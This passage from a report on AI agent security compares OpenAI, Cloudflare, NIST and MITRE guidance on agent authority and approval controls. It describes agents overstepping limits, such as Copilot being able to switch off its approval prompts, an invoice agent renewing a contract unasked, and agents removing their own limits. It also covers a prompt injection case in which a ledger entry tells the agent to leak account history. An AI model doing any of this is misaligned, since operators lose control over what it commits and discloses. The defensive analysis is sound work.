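The word "independent" is important because Copilot could turn off the approval prompts that seemed to limit its maximum completed effect to editing files. Before counting a boundary, an analyst has to find out whether the agent can change it, which requires the kind of calculation shown for the settings file and the task runner.

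The guide also gives an example of overreach without an attacker. An invoice agent detects that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it to continue its work. The vendor and the amount are both within the agent's limits, but renewal commits the company to a contract, which was not part of the task. OpenAI recommends requiring separate approval for new commitments while letting routine invoices go through.

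OpenAI sells agents, so it has an interest in presenting their risks as manageable. The guide gives no evidence of how well its controls work. It assigns much of the responsibility to the customer, including deciding who may use an agent and what authority to delegate. Its measures are still useful because a company can apply them to any vendor's product.

### A ceiling for each task

Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, sets out a more exact scheme for the network company Cloudflare. A person or system defines a template for each kind of task before the agent starts. If T is the set of actions in the template, U the authority of whoever started the task, G the agent service's own authority and P what the owners of the resources allow, the agent's ceiling is

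C₀ = T ∩ U ∩ G ∩ P.

This adds limits from the task and the resource owners to the intersection rule. During the task, authority can shrink but not grow, so Cₜ₊₁ ⊆ Cₜ. Silverlock calls the mechanism that shrinks it the Trust Ratchet.

In the worked example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers every night and posts a summary to the finance team. It is also allowed to contact the processor's support desk. The harness fetches the report, recognises it as protected, and withholds it from the model until every enforcement point has confirmed that the agent can no longer contact the processor or its support desk. A ledger entry later contains an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case, and the harness blocks the agent's attempt to follow it.

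Muruaga's forbidden pairs also use a session's history to block a dangerous combination. The Trust Ratchet acts earlier, before the model sees the protected data, and waits for all parts of the system to agree. Silverlock acknowledges that it too can block harmless work. A person can't restore the lost authority during the task, so someone has to authorise a new task.

The scheme does not solve the problem of an agent serving several people at once. Suppose Alice is allowed to see revenue figures and Bob is not. If the agent summarises a discussion using Alice's sources and Bob then asks about it, a full answer leaks the figures. Giving Bob an answer prepared for Alice also leaks them. Restricting the agent to what both may see makes it less useful to Alice. Silverlock is not comfortable saying that anyone can build a complete solution today.

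Cloudflare is also a vendor, and the design suits a company that sells control over network traffic. Silverlock presents an architecture and an example but no test results. The logic of the ceiling holds without Cloudflare's products, provided the agent can't bypass the checks.

### What commenters told NIST

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for comments on agent security. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* names three sources of risk: hostile data, insecure models, and harmful actions that a model takes without any hostile input. According to its *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026), NIST received over 500 responses and will use them to develop a supplement on agents for its main catalogue of security controls.

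*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new security threats and that worries about these threats hold back adoption. Commenters also widely agreed that established security principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

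The filings differ more on how to do this. *Securing AI Agent Systems*, the Technology Policy Institute think tank's review of more than 80 substantive comments, describes agent identity as a separate debate. Many companies wanted agents to have their own verifiable identities, but their proposals ranged from ordinary scoped credentials to a naming service based on internet domains.

Isolation is another point of difference. Cognition AI, which makes coding agents, argued for virtual machines over containers because containers share the host computer's kernel. That is a sound reason, but IBM's testers reached other customers' code through network and storage access, and a virtual machine could have had the same access.

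Several commenters, including Perplexity and CrowdStrike, agreed that at least one fixed check has to sit outside the model, and the cases in earlier sections support this. Anthropic and Microsoft said that official definitions of a security incident do not fit cases where an authorized agent causes harm.

### Changed settings, with and without an attacker

The agencies recommend two catalogues for threat modelling. One is ATLAS, in which the nonprofit MITRE lists techniques for attacking AI systems. The other comes from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks. The agencies warn that both focus on flaws in language models and may miss threats particular to agents.

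That criticism is somewhat too broad. OWASP published a separate list for agents in December 2025, and the agencies include it in their further reading. The list's entry on identity and privilege abuse covers attackers who exploit authority that agents inherit or delegate. ATLAS technique AML.T0081 deals directly with agents' settings.

MITRE's *Modify AI Agent Configuration* describes an adversary changing an agent's configuration files so that the change outlasts a single agent and affects every agent that shares the files. Configuration includes much of the control surface: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), knowledge sources, connected tools' settings, and security settings such as those that require a person's approval. The technique covers the attack on Copilot's approval setting, and the poisoning of OpenClaw's instructions also fits.

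The definition concerns the agent's own configuration, so it may not cover the project task file that Kiro could write, which belongs to the editor. It also describes an adversary's act, which is only one of the three origins of an unwanted change. The technique does not apply if an agent disables its own approval prompts to finish a job, so an investigator has to know what led to an edit before classifying it under this technique.

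On 16 October 2026, NIST and two of the US agencies behind the joint guidance published ten voluntary practices, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, so the definition excludes prompt injection. It could include an agent removing its own limits without outside prompting.

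The practices are meant mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though deployers may use them too. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga objects that the recommended monitoring covers the model, harness, host and network but leaves out identity systems and access tokens. This omission is serious for a company whose systems receive requests from someone else's agent, because its own access logs may be its only evidence.

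Taken together, the two definitions cover hostile and spontaneous changes but leave out simple mistakes that are too small to count as incidents.

### How well the documents cover the threats

In the table, "specific" means the document describes the threat and offers a control an engineer could test. "General" means only a broader rule applies, and "partial" means the document covers only some forms of the threat.

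| Threat | Joint guidance | MITRE AML.T0081 | OpenAI guide | Cloudflare model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent has more authority than the requester | Partial: describes the fault, but gives no exact rule | No | General: check on whose behalf the agent acts | Specific: intersect both sets of rights |
| Strangers' text | Partial: filters, and approval for high-impact actions | No | Specific: trace the text to an action and test the boundary | Specific: close outward routes before protected data arrives |
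| Delegation chains | General: expiry times and recorded grants | No | General: narrower tokens, with revocation passed on | Partial: one ceiling per task, but no answer for several users |
| Self-edited settings | General: a one-sentence ban on agents changing their own privileges | Partial: attackers' changes only | General: test whether controls resist tampering | General: keep controls outside the model |
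| Standing approvals | Partial: stale "allow" decisions | No | General: prefer time-limited grants | Specific: no approval can widen a running task |
| Changes no attacker caused | Partial: harmful shortcuts, but little on settings | No | Partial: the subscription renewal | General: the ceiling applies whatever the cause |

The joint guidance covers the widest range of threats but is rarely the most precise. Its ban on self-editing is a single item in a list about third-party components. The item refers to privileges, so a reader could easily conclude that protecting the permission rules is enough. Given the Kiro flaws, a threat model should extend the ban to any file that another program acts on.

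The guidance's other weak point is standing approvals. The agencies recognize that an old authorization can be dangerous, but their example is a decision the software has cached. They recommend that a person approve high-impact actions, but don't consider that the person's answer may become a lasting rule. Silverlock handles this better by separating approving one action from changing the template. A policy owner reviews template changes, which apply only to later tasks. Silverlock also warns against widening a template just because the agent keeps being refused, since an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine.

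On delegation, the standards for passing authority between agents are more detailed than any of these documents, and an analyst should use them directly.

### Caution and faster adoption

The agencies point out that the results of agent security tests can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". Until methods improve, they want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

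America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* argues that many US government agencies could gain a great deal from agents but hold back because of a risk-averse culture and security fears. It adds that many organisations cite the lack of strong standards as a reason to postpone or abandon projects. On this view, better security guidance can speed up adoption.

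Industry groups worry that such guidance could become too demanding. The trade association CCIA (2026) warned NIST that blanket rules could hold back useful agents without making anyone meaningfully safer. According to the Technology Policy Institute's review, an association of app developers adds that requirements designed for the largest companies could shut out small ones. That concern applies even to the joint guidance, which is voluntary. A small firm would struggle to run a cryptographic registry, attestation and a central check on every request, and might sensibly choose an agent with so little access that it needs fewer of these controls.

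The think tank CNAS warns that without mature security frameworks, adoption may stall from too much caution or continue unchecked until a serious breach. The joint guidance recommends staged deployment to avoid both outcomes, but it doesn't say what evidence justifies moving to the next stage. It tells organisations to rely on continuous evaluation, although the agencies that issued it consider current evaluations unreliable.

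OpenAI's maximum completed effect could provide part of the missing test. If the worst an agent can finish alone is a draft that someone will read or a change that someone can reverse, a company can reasonably expand its use quickly and learn from mistakes. If the agent can send money, publish software or disclose records, good test results are not enough, and the agencies' caution seems right until a control outside the agent limits the damage.
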